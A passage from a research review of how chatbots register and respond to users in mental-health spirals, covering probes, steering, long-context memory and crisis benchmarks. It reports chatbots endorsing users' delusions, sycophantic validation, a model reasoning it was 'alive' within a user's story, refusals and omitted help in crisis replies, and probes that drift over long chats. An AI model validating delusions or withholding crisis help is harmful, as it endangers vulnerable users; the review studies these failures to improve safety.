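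The researchers then gave each model 300 requests for advice, using Cheng and colleagues' prompts to elicit its assumptions about the user before it replied. The more strongly the original model assumed that a user wanted validation, the more validating its reply tended to be (a correlation of 0.31). This correlation was between 0.15 and 0.35 in three of the retrained models, but near zero (−0.02) in the model trained on exploitative users. That model's replies tended to be more validating when it assumed more strongly that the user was right (a correlation of 0.35).

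That model was more inclined than the others to assume that users wanted validation rather than objectivity, yet its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures. Its descriptions of users may explain this. One user had done a great deal for her husband that year and didn't feel like helping him negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance, while the retrained model described her as using the task for "emotional leverage". Words related to manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage appeared in 36% of the retrained model's descriptions, compared with 8% or less of the other models' descriptions.

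Two models can both assume that a user wants validation, yet one may reply warmly and the other coolly. A less sycophantic reply also doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the user better. The suspicious model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. Its response to ambiguous requests was the same whether the user's five earlier requests had been kind or exploitative. The model trained on helpful users did respond to that history, so the study doesn't show that a favorable view of users is equally resistant to evidence.

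This result is a correlation from a deliberately distorted model, so it doesn't overturn the steering experiments on Llama. Even in the original model, a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how validating the replies were. But the result does show that a model's assumption about what the user wants doesn't determine the reply on its own.

Cheng and colleagues warn that "there may be an unidentified latent causal mediator", or that their probe directions may capture features of language that merely accompany the assumptions. For example, a general tendency towards warmth could make a model both describe a user as wanting support and write a supportive reply. Steering that tendency would then change the reply even if the assumption played no part.

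One of their checks leaves this possibility open. If a direction represents the assumption, steering along it should also change how the model describes the user. The description changed as expected for 17 of 27 probes on Llama-70B and 15 of 36 on Llama-8B. For the rest, steering didn't reliably change the model's description of what the user wants, even though the directions were labeled as representing it.

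## Can a model follow a decline over hundreds of messages?

A model could correctly identify Ana's mood, sleep and wishes every week and still not detect that she is getting worse. To detect that, it has to compare her current state with her earlier one. Nobody appears to have tested whether models do this for a user's mental health, and Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state but did not find one. Other experiments cover parts of the problem, beginning with whether the model still has the earlier messages.

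### What is left of the first week

A language model can use only the text inside its context window, the largest amount it can process at once. These windows have grown quickly, as Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) describe in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. The original ChatGPT had room for 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. GPT-4o has room for 128,000, and some models from late 2025 accept one or two million. Nicholls and colleagues argue that spirals could not have taken their present form without this growth, because a chatbot with a tiny window can't sustain a shared story for weeks.

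A long conversation can fill even a large window. The simulated delusional conversation in their study ran to 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 260 tokens a turn. At that rate GPT-4o's window would hold about 500 turns, while the longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 5,067 messages. If the product drops the oldest messages once the window is full, Ana's chat loses the ones in which she slept six hours and suspected a faulty sensor. The remaining messages show a user who sleeps two hours and is certain of her theory, as Ben's did from the start. No probe could then distinguish Ana from Ben, because the difference between them is no longer in the input.

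Saved memories can bring back some older material, but short notes record facts better than trends. If "sleeps two hours" replaces "sleeps six hours", the decline disappears from the record. If both notes stay but neither has a date, the record doesn't show which came first. Memory can also carry a delusion into a new chat. Nicholls and colleagues point out that interactions that used to reset each session can now continue for weeks or months, with the chatbot keeping the same stance. So a memory feature might preserve the story Ana shares with the chatbot but not the evidence that she was once well.

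### Old and new versions of the same fact

Even if everything Ana wrote is still in the window, the model has to use the right version of each fact. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* by asking models for the current value of facts that change during a conversation, such as how a user prefers to learn. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was nearly perfect in long contexts where nothing changed, but its accuracy fell as the number of outdated values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers in one test, 331 gave an old value of the right fact.

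Newer models handle simple updates well. GPT-5 answered all 36 prompts correctly when each contained 256 old values. But newer models still often fail on more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the current state directly.

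A model that answers with an outdated value may still represent the current one. The researchers trained a linear probe to pick the current value out of 21 candidates, then applied it to dialogues where the model had answered with an outdated value. The probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in a Llama model, compared with 3% to 6% when they shuffled the labels. In Qwen, the share of attention on outdated values was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

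Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that has one layer and copies each value with a probability equal to the attention it receives. If the current value has the attention score s_c and the old values have scores s_i, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

P(current) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + Σ e^(s_i))

If Ana has reported six, then four, then two hours of sleep, and all three mentions have the same attention score, the current figure gets a third of the attention and the outdated ones get the rest. With 64 outdated figures that have equal scores, the current one would need a score about 4.2 higher to keep half the attention. In several real models, redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of the errors in which the model gave an old value, and left nearly all the correct answers intact.

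Mentioning an outdated fact can make a model more likely to repeat it, even when the mention says the fact has changed. Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 15% to 37% when the researchers moved a remark that a preference was *no longer* current to a place nearer the question. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either version. So if Ana writes in week five that she used to sleep six hours, a clinician would hear evidence of decline, while a small model might become more likely to treat her as someone who sleeps six hours. It would seem to have lost track of her, even if a probe could still find in its activations that she now sleeps two hours. But the researchers asked for the fact directly, and nobody in Ana's chat asks how she is sleeping.

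An informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested a more drastic change, in which a different person took over the chat. In sets of 48 conversations, the first two user messages fitted one age group and the next three fitted another. A probe for age switched almost at once when the text announced the new user, and within two turns on average when it didn't. One reader objected that the probe might be picking up leaked information. The experimenter had trained it on conversations that ended with the words "I think the age of this user is", and a child's messages were about dinosaurs while an adult's were about office memos. The probe could have been responding to that prompt or to the topics, and only a test on different kinds of conversation would rule this out. The experimenter also stopped counting turns the first time the probe gave the new age, so a brief fluctuation would have counted as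 recognition. Even a sound result would only show that a model can replace its picture of one user with another, whereas following Ana's decline requires it to remember what she was like earlier.

### A standard of truth that moves

Part of Ana's decline is her growing certainty about an unfounded theory. To recognise this as a decline, a model needs some stable indication that the theory is unfounded. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such an indication can shift during the conversation.

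They began with yes/no questions that have clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They presented each question to Gemma 3 27B with both possible answers already filled in, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression then learned to give factual answers a high score, φ. To summarise how well this direction separates true from false, they added up a margin over all the questions q:

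margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, the question subtracts 2 from the margin. A negative margin means the direction now ranks false answers as more factual than true ones.

The first, preliminary test used a short exchange in which it was "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative, so the direction might have tracked the answer the model was *supposed* to give, which is usually the true one. To separate the expected answer from the true one, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by what was really true, and used the resulting direction from then on.

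They then replayed the conversation about the model's consciousness and a second one, also from another model, in which the chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly where it was. Gemma's own answers changed as well:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
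|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% (either conversation) |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

Fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved the margin. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, though still far less than the conversations had. But any protection from a fictional framing can fade. Mehta and colleagues note that some conversations in the real logs seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real delusion.

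Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs, and two further results support this view. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with a request to review the chatbot's conduct and then a reply criticising its earlier claims, the margin recovered substantially, though not fully. A permanent change in what the model had learned could not reverse so quickly. The idea of a shifting role is similar to persona drift, in which a model's internal state moves away from its usual assistant character.

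Even if the chatbot is only playing a role, that may be enough to hide Ana's delusion from it. If the model comes to represent "the pattern is real and other people want it" as factual within her chat, the gap between her beliefs and what it represents as true stays small, and that gap should have revealed her delusion. Her sleep may be a more reliable clue. It is general medical knowledge that someone who sleeps two hours and feels no need for more may be entering a manic episode, and the model's representations of general facts stayed mostly stable in the experiment. Nobody has tested whether the model would still apply that knowledge to Ana.

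A probe for false beliefs that was fitted on short chats could also mislead researchers. It might work well on Ana's first messages, then classify her delusion as true in week five. Interventions have the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that normally made it treat the claims in questions as true. The same steering made it treat them as false after the chakra conversation, but still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. An intervention that passes its tests on opening messages could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect at message 500.

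These results come from a handful of conversations. The main probe readings were taken after an answer was already in place, so they don't show that the direction produces the model's answers. Using a bigger model doesn't obviously help, since the effect was strongest in the 27B version of Gemma, somewhat weaker at 12B and almost absent at 4B.

### Probes that keep working, and readings that drift

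A direction can keep its meaning as a conversation continues. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) fitted probes for four states of the model itself (happy or sad, interested or bored, focused or distracted, impulsive or planning) in eight open-weight models. They trained the probes on single replies and used them in ten-turn conversations. To check that the probes still worked, they regenerated replies with an added instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", deleted the instruction and took a reading from the new reply. On turns two to ten, the readings for opposite instructions still differed in the expected way for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was clear in 31. The differences for interest and impulsivity were smaller than on the first turn.

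Ten turns about moving house or baking bread are a mild test, though, because nothing in those conversations challenged the meaning of "happy" the way the chakra conversation challenged what counts as true. The probes also measured the chatbot's tone, which may not reflect a user's distress.

The readings drifted even in these ordinary chats. Averaged over the eight models, the happiness reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations between the first and tenth turns, with the largest change at the start. Any trend in Ana's distress readings would therefore need to be compared with readings from equally long chats with users who stayed well.

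Asking a model for a rating is no substitute for probing it. When Martorell and Bianchi had the models rate their own happiness from 0 to 9 at each turn, the ratings rose while the probe readings fell. This also casts doubt on the rising support-seeking scores that Cheng and colleagues obtained by prompting. Asking the question also shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. A test that inserts a question into Ana's chat to see whether her distress "comes back" therefore needs a comparison with a neutral question in the same place.

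Length also creates a more mechanical problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages over every token dilutes a brief harmful passage in a long document, and one that weights tokens by attention raised too many false alarms. Their new design uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, which helped with long inputs but didn't fully solve the problems with multi-turn conversations.

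Taking the maximum score works for detecting a cyberattack, because a single passage can reveal one, but it works badly for tracking a decline. The probe would register Ana's most alarming message and keep the same score whether she then recovered or got worse. A probe for decline must take the order of the readings into account, for example by comparing the average of the last fifty messages with the average of the first fifty. That comparison is only valid if the direction still represents the same thing in the later messages.

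A narrower task provides some encouraging evidence that a probe can keep working when the context changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) examined a probe that detects when a model has mixed up which detail belongs to which item in its context. Without refitting, the probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changed together, it kept that advantage in five. But these were different prompts, and none contained weeks of a user persuading the model of something.

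### What a longer history does to the replies

In real spirals, the chatbot's own earlier messages seem to affect what it writes next more than the user's do. Mehta and colleagues separately estimated how much each party influenced itself and the other. The strength of the chatbot's influence on itself was still detectably related to its level 17 chatbot messages earlier, while for the user's influence on the chatbot, that relationship lasted only four messages. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, the accumulated effect of its earlier endorsements multiplied the odds of another endorsement by more than seven.

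One would expect this pattern from a system that continues its own story and gives little weight to changes in the user. But Mehta and colleagues caution that their labels describe the content of messages, not the user's distress or the chatbot's internal state.

Nicholls and colleagues tested how conversation history affects chatbots' replies. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation with GPT-5 Instant. They then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by the same test messages. Lee proposes stopping his psychiatric medication in one message and cutting off his family in another. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and on safe ones, such as questioning it or suggesting outside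 help.

The same conversation history made some models riskier and others safer. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history and didn't change significantly. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer, with Claude's safety score rising from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns and GPT-5.2's from 1.71 to 2.71. A test that used only opening messages would have underestimated GPT-4o's risk and GPT-5.2's safety in long conversations.

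The safer models' replies drew on what Lee had told them. GPT-5.2 returned to his earlier remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he felt certain of, and called it a warning sign of over-reliance. In one case, Claude's reply included its reasoning, apparently by mistake. The reasoning treated events in the conversation as possible symptoms and Lee's long-standing depression as a vulnerability.

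This is good evidence that a model can treat a long history as information about the user's health, but weaker evidence that it follows a *trend*. Nearly all the improvement came with the first 50 turns. Lee got much worse over the next 66, yet GPT-5.2's replies stayed largely the same and Claude's safety score slipped to 2.47. In one reply to the full history, Claude assured Lee that it wasn't denying his awakening, even as it warned him against gathering followers. A model that reacts to alarming statements in its context, regardless of their order, could produce the same scores. Rearranging the history so that Lee seems to recover would help distinguish the two, because a model that follows the trend should express less concern.

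The study has other limits. It used one invented patient and mostly collected a single reply to each test message. The longer history was also more extreme, so length and content changed together. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released newer ones.

In one test message, used only with the full history, the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test and asked each model to assess its own conduct. GPT-4o defended itself. Gemini, which had been elaborating Lee's delusion, wrote that it had failed to respond properly to "the escalating markers of a mental health crisis". The request made it fairly obvious what to look for, so Gemini may have put the signs together only then. But the signs were still available to it, and it could describe them as an escalation once the question was no longer part of Lee's story.

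## When a chatbot recognises that a user is in trouble, does it act?

Gemini said that Lee was in crisis only when the researchers asked it to review its own conduct. Other studies have measured how often a model apparently notices that a user is in trouble but replies inadequately. They mostly cover conversations about suicide and self-harm, where clinicians largely agree on what a good reply contains.

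### Incomplete help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages, and nearly all the conversations have either one or three of them. Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria, which a language model drafted from a clinician's notes and the clinician then revised. Some criteria concern identification, meaning whether the reply shows that the model has recognised the crisis. Others concern resources, such as a particular crisis service or safety step that the situation calls for.

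The researchers collected replies from 25 models, and a panel of three language models judged the final reply in each conversation. The panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other. The recognition-action gap is then a conditional probability:

gap = P(reply misses at least one resource criterion | reply meets every identification criterion)

Across all the models, the gap was 35.3%, or 12,824 of the 36,337 replies that showed full recognition. It was 15.9% for the highest-scoring model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and 69.6% for the worst.

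These figures mostly reflect incomplete help rather than no help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the gap conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. The 5.5% with no route would amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis, if the sample is representative. Often the advice was generic where the clinician had wanted something specific. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the model had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, which was the only one that counted. A language model did most of this coding, and one of the researchers checked 20 cases.

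The gap also depends on what the model writes. If a model registers a crisis internally but doesn't mention it, the reply fails the identification criteria and the gap excludes it. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of those criteria, so the gap leaves out most of its replies.

Other results also suggest that models avoid doing harm but don't do much to help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies and 98.2% of those for not moralising, but only 46% of those for calming the situation down. Inability doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers showed 22 of the models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had failed. Most of the lost marks were on criteria that the model could apply correctly when it saw them, though it didn't judge the other reply to be better. So part of the gap may exist because models and clinicians use different standards for a good reply.

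Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter between the model and the researchers. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts on conversations with an escalating pattern and 13% of those about psychosis, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty message in 1.7% of attempts. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, so people using Anthropic's own app may never encounter it.

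### Telling the model what it is looking at

If failing to recognise a crisis were the main problem, labelling the crisis for the model should improve its reply. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal*, using eight models and more than 3,000 posts from collections about suicide and self-harm. They gave each model the post alone, with a label describing its content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, or with both the label and the protocol.

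The labels made models less likely to refuse but didn't make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one flagged problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. That share rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Some models' replies became less inattentive but gave more bad information, such as support services that were irrelevant or not credible.

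The protocol worked much better, significantly reducing flagged problems in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. With both the protocol and the label, the flagged share on Reddit fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%. The same team developed the protocol and the scoring rubric, which a language model applied, so the protocol may have steered the models towards what the rubric rewarded. Even so, the models in this study evidently needed instructions more than a diagnosis.

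A model can also engage less with a user as signs of risk increase. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed one more risk factor in each message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. As the risk factors accumulated, the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. But each disclosure also made the conversation longer, so length could have caused some of the change.

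### Distress inside a delusion

People in a delusional spiral may describe their distress as part of a revelation or a mission. *Lost in Delusion* tested whether this weakens a chatbot's response. It based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. These users believed, for example, that the AI was godlike or that they had received a spiritual calling. A language model played each user in two versions of a 16-turn conversation, one with the delusion and one without it. In both versions, the user's distress rose on the same schedule from none to mild to moderate, and the last four turns added thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others.

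To measure recognition, the researchers asked six chatbots to assess the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, the chatbots gave the highest rating, moderate, in 93.6% to 100% of turns without the delusion and 88.1% to 99.4% of turns with it. The researchers then counted how often the chatbots directed the user to professional or social support when they were not asked to assess distress first. OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of turns without the delusion and 8.3% of turns with it. Qwen3-30B intervened at least once in the final phase of 37% of the conversations without a delusion and 11% of those with one.

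The effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened *more* often when the user was delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude at least partly endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller open models.

*Lost in Delusion* presents this as a failure to act on recognised distress. That is only partly convincing, because asking a model to rate distress may prompt recognition that wouldn't otherwise happen. A safe response also requires recognising the delusion, and some of the models were bad at this. When asked whether the user held delusional beliefs, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, so its collapse may be partly a failure of recognition. Qwen3-30B is a better example of recognition without action, since it identified delusional turns with an F1 of 0.87 but rarely intervened.

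Asking the four open models to assess the user's distress before replying also made them less likely to enable harm, but mainly when the user wasn't delusional. In one conversation with a delusional user, a model correctly identified the distress and then wrote a reply that enabled passive self-harm. The only method that significantly reduced agreement with delusions was having the model both assess the delusion and write itself a recommendation for how to respond.

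### Newer models in real spirals

Simulated users tend to be tidier than real ones. *DelusionEval* instead replays 589 distinct histories from the original chat logs, each up to 20 messages long. At every user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation so far and had it write the next reply. They left that reply out of the conversation and continued with the original transcript, so a better reply could not change what the user said next. GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours.

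The table shows two of these behaviours, each measured on histories that the researchers had selected for that behaviour:

| Model | Endorses the delusion | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 37% |
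| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% | 6% |

The original chatbots are a misleading baseline. They were mostly GPT-4o, but GPT-4o endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers reran it on the same histories. They had chosen those histories because the chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. The original product may also have supplied memories or hidden instructions that the rerun lacked. The GPT-4o rerun is the fairer comparison, and GPT-5.4 still does far better than the rerun.

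Agreeing with a delusion and failing to respond to a crisis are also different problems. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in most replies but discouraged self-harm as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The self-harm figures come from only six people, so small differences between models mean little.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably safer. The average rate of four delusion-related behaviours rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Mini did better (11.2%) than both the full model and the smaller Nano (18%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.6 percentage points lower when it was set to reason for longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

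GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies. That share rose to 41.1% when each history started with another 350 messages from the original conversation.

*DelusionEval* scores only the replies, but one reasoning trace suggests that a model set aside a correct fact for the sake of a story. In a conversation about AI sentience, Qwen3.5-397B reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

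### A measurement inside the model

The most quoted internal measurement of the gap comes from a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It used 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether each case needed action. A program then searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider", and found them for 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, a sensitivity of 45.1%.

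Basu and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the physicians' labels from the model's activations, averaged over all the tokens of the input. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents internally and what it does.

The subtraction mixes two different measures, because sensitivity depends on the choice of cutoff and AUROC doesn't. For illustration, suppose the probe's scores for hazards and for benign cases form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

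AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 98.2% requires d to be about 2.97, and the same probe then gives very different results at different cutoffs:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations above the benign average | Hazards caught (sensitivity) | Benign cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 83% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 7% |
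| 1.0 | 98% | 16% |

Even this excellent probe catches no more hazards than the model's answers did if the cutoff is strict enough. The performance of real systems depends just as much on the cutoff. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports that, for one type of finding, a medical model caught 99.4% of the cases that had it at the default cutoff but cleared only 10.8% of the normal cases. At a higher cutoff, it caught 74% and cleared 81.9%.

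A cutoff that works well for one kind of text may be useless for another. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the best cutoff for a probe on Llama-3-8B was 0.64 for textbook language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial language.

The gap in the triage study remains even with comparable cutoffs, however. The model's answers wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases, or 16%, and at that rate the illustrative probe catches 98% of hazards. The published accuracy also supports this, without assuming bell curves. The layer-23 probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%.

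### What the probe had that the model didn't

A bigger problem is how the researchers scored the model's answers. Their program missed recommendations in the third person, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%. This shrinks the gap between the model and a probe that caught at least 90% of the hazards to between 17 and 27 points.

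The probe was also trained on the physicians' labels. In each round it was trained on 320 labelled cases and then classified the other 80, but the model had to infer from a short instruction which cases the physicians would label as hazards. This wasn't obvious, since the hazards included 21 cases about privacy, where a sensible answer might not tell anyone to call a doctor.

The probe could also have relied on differences in who wrote the cases. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. Labelling every physician-written case a hazard would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the benign cases, for an AUROC of about 0.83, without any medical knowledge. Probes at the earliest layer, where the model has done little beyond looking up the words, reached 0.96. Basu and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so much of the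 probe's success could come from wording and style.

The performance of self-harm probes depends heavily on details of the test data. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on four small models with the same method and two sets of social media posts. AUROCs were 0.92 to 0.97 on one set and 0.70 to 0.82 on the other, which contained more figurative language. The probes missed self-harm in metaphors and wrongly flagged posts that promoted mental health awareness.

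The gap between probes and answers can almost vanish when researchers score both on the same scale. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used AUROC to score both on predicting which cancer patients would die. A probe trained on patients with 11 kinds of cancer beat the model's own answers by only 0.01. This shows that a good probe doesn't always predict much better than the model's answers. But predicting death is a different task from spotting a hazard, so the triage gap may still be real.

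Another way to avoid the problem is to compare the model's stated reasoning with its stated decision. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, models identified the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't follow it in their final decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model. A lower rate didn't necessarily mean better decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate because it committed to an action more readily, and that action was often wrong.

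The triage study is therefore evidence of a gap, but the gap is smaller than 53 points and less certain. The study also provides little evidence about crises like those in the chat logs, because only two of its 144 hazards concerned suicide.

### Interventions on the activations

If the model had encoded the hazards but failed to mention them, strengthening that information should have improved its answers. Basu and colleagues tried four ways to strengthen it, one of them on a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Changing the concepts related to a hazard corrected at most 22% of the hazards that Steerling had missed, and made it miss about half of those it had caught. Changing random concepts worked about as well.

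Researchers raised 20 of Qwen's internal features associated with hazards to the levels seen in correct answers, but this changed none of the model's verdicts. They also shifted the activations at layer 22 towards those seen when the model caught a hazard. At ordinary strength, this corrected six missed cases and made six correct answers wrong. At five times that strength, it corrected 16 and made five wrong.

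The most successful method steered the model at layer 23 along a direction **v**, the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones. At ordinary strength, this worked no better than steering along a random direction. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss four of the 65 it had caught. The researchers don't report how the steering affected the benign cases, so the model may simply have become more likely to flag a hazard whether or not there was one.

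The direction **v** had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction separating hazards from benign cases, which means that the caught hazards lay further along the hazard direction, on average, than the missed ones. The model may therefore have encoded the missed hazards more weakly, in which case the failure would begin with recognition.

Goel and colleagues intervened on refusals instead. They used examples unrelated to suicide to find a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They then erased that direction from two small models as they answered posts about suicide and self-harm. Explicit refusals almost disappeared. But on the Reddit posts, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 49.8% to 38.4%, and the share with a flagged problem rose from 44.7% to 71.4%.

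The clinicians' protocol also shifted Phi-4-mini's activations away from refusal. When the researchers reversed that shift but left the protocol and label in the prompt, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were flagged for a problem. So most of the protocol's benefit must have come from something other than making the model more willing to engage.

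## Why would a model that registers trouble go on agreeing?

If a model encodes that a user is in trouble but still agrees with them, something else must be shaping the reply. Researchers have tested several possible causes by changing them, either inside the model or in its training, and checking whether the replies changed.

### Tone

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. The user had painted a flood six months before it happened and a person before meeting them, and was now scared to paint disasters. The researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting emotion vectors, which they had computed from stories about each emotion. Each vector they applied was a tenth as long as a typical activation at the layer they steered.

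| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Disagrees politely, suggests a test with a sealed, dated painting and a witness, and says the user might talk to someone about the anxiety |
| Towards "loving" | Calls the paintings a gift and suggests painting hope and healing |
| Away from "loving" | Disagrees more bluntly and no longer mentions the user's fear |
| Away from "calm" | Swears, says the user is having a mental breakdown, and tells them in capitals to see a psychiatrist at once |

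The user's words were the same each time, so a change in tone was enough to turn disagreement into endorsement. The reply written with less "calm" also mentions delusions of reference, a symptom of psychosis in which a person believes that unrelated events are about them. The model can therefore connect this message with psychosis, although its normal reply doesn't mention it.

That doesn't show that the model had made the connection while praising the user's gift. Steering away from "calm" might make it treat any odd message as a sign of a breakdown. Researchers could test this by applying the same steering to a harmless message, and by probing for signs of psychosis while the model writes the loving reply.

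In a wider set of tests, steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Without steering, the "loving" reading was high while the model affirmed a user who believed their late grandfather was flickering the lights, and fell when the model began to push back.

A model can also sound warm while disagreeing. One user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the chatbot really listened. The "loving" and "empathetic" readings were high before and after the model's assistant training. Before training, the model expressed some concern but said it was honoured by the user's trust and spoke of their "special connection". After training, it called the isolation a warning sign. The readings had also shifted from "elated" towards "weary" and "gloomy", so the important difference may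 have been how pleased the reply sounded rather than how caring it was.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to give warmer replies. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. The warmer models were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary of the work (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). The vulnerable users' words evidently affected the answers by making them worse.

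### Persona drift

A language model can play many characters besides the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 of them, from consultants to ghosts, while answering the same 240 questions. For each character they averaged the activations over the model's replies, and they did the same for replies the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

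**v** = **m**_assistant − **m**_characters

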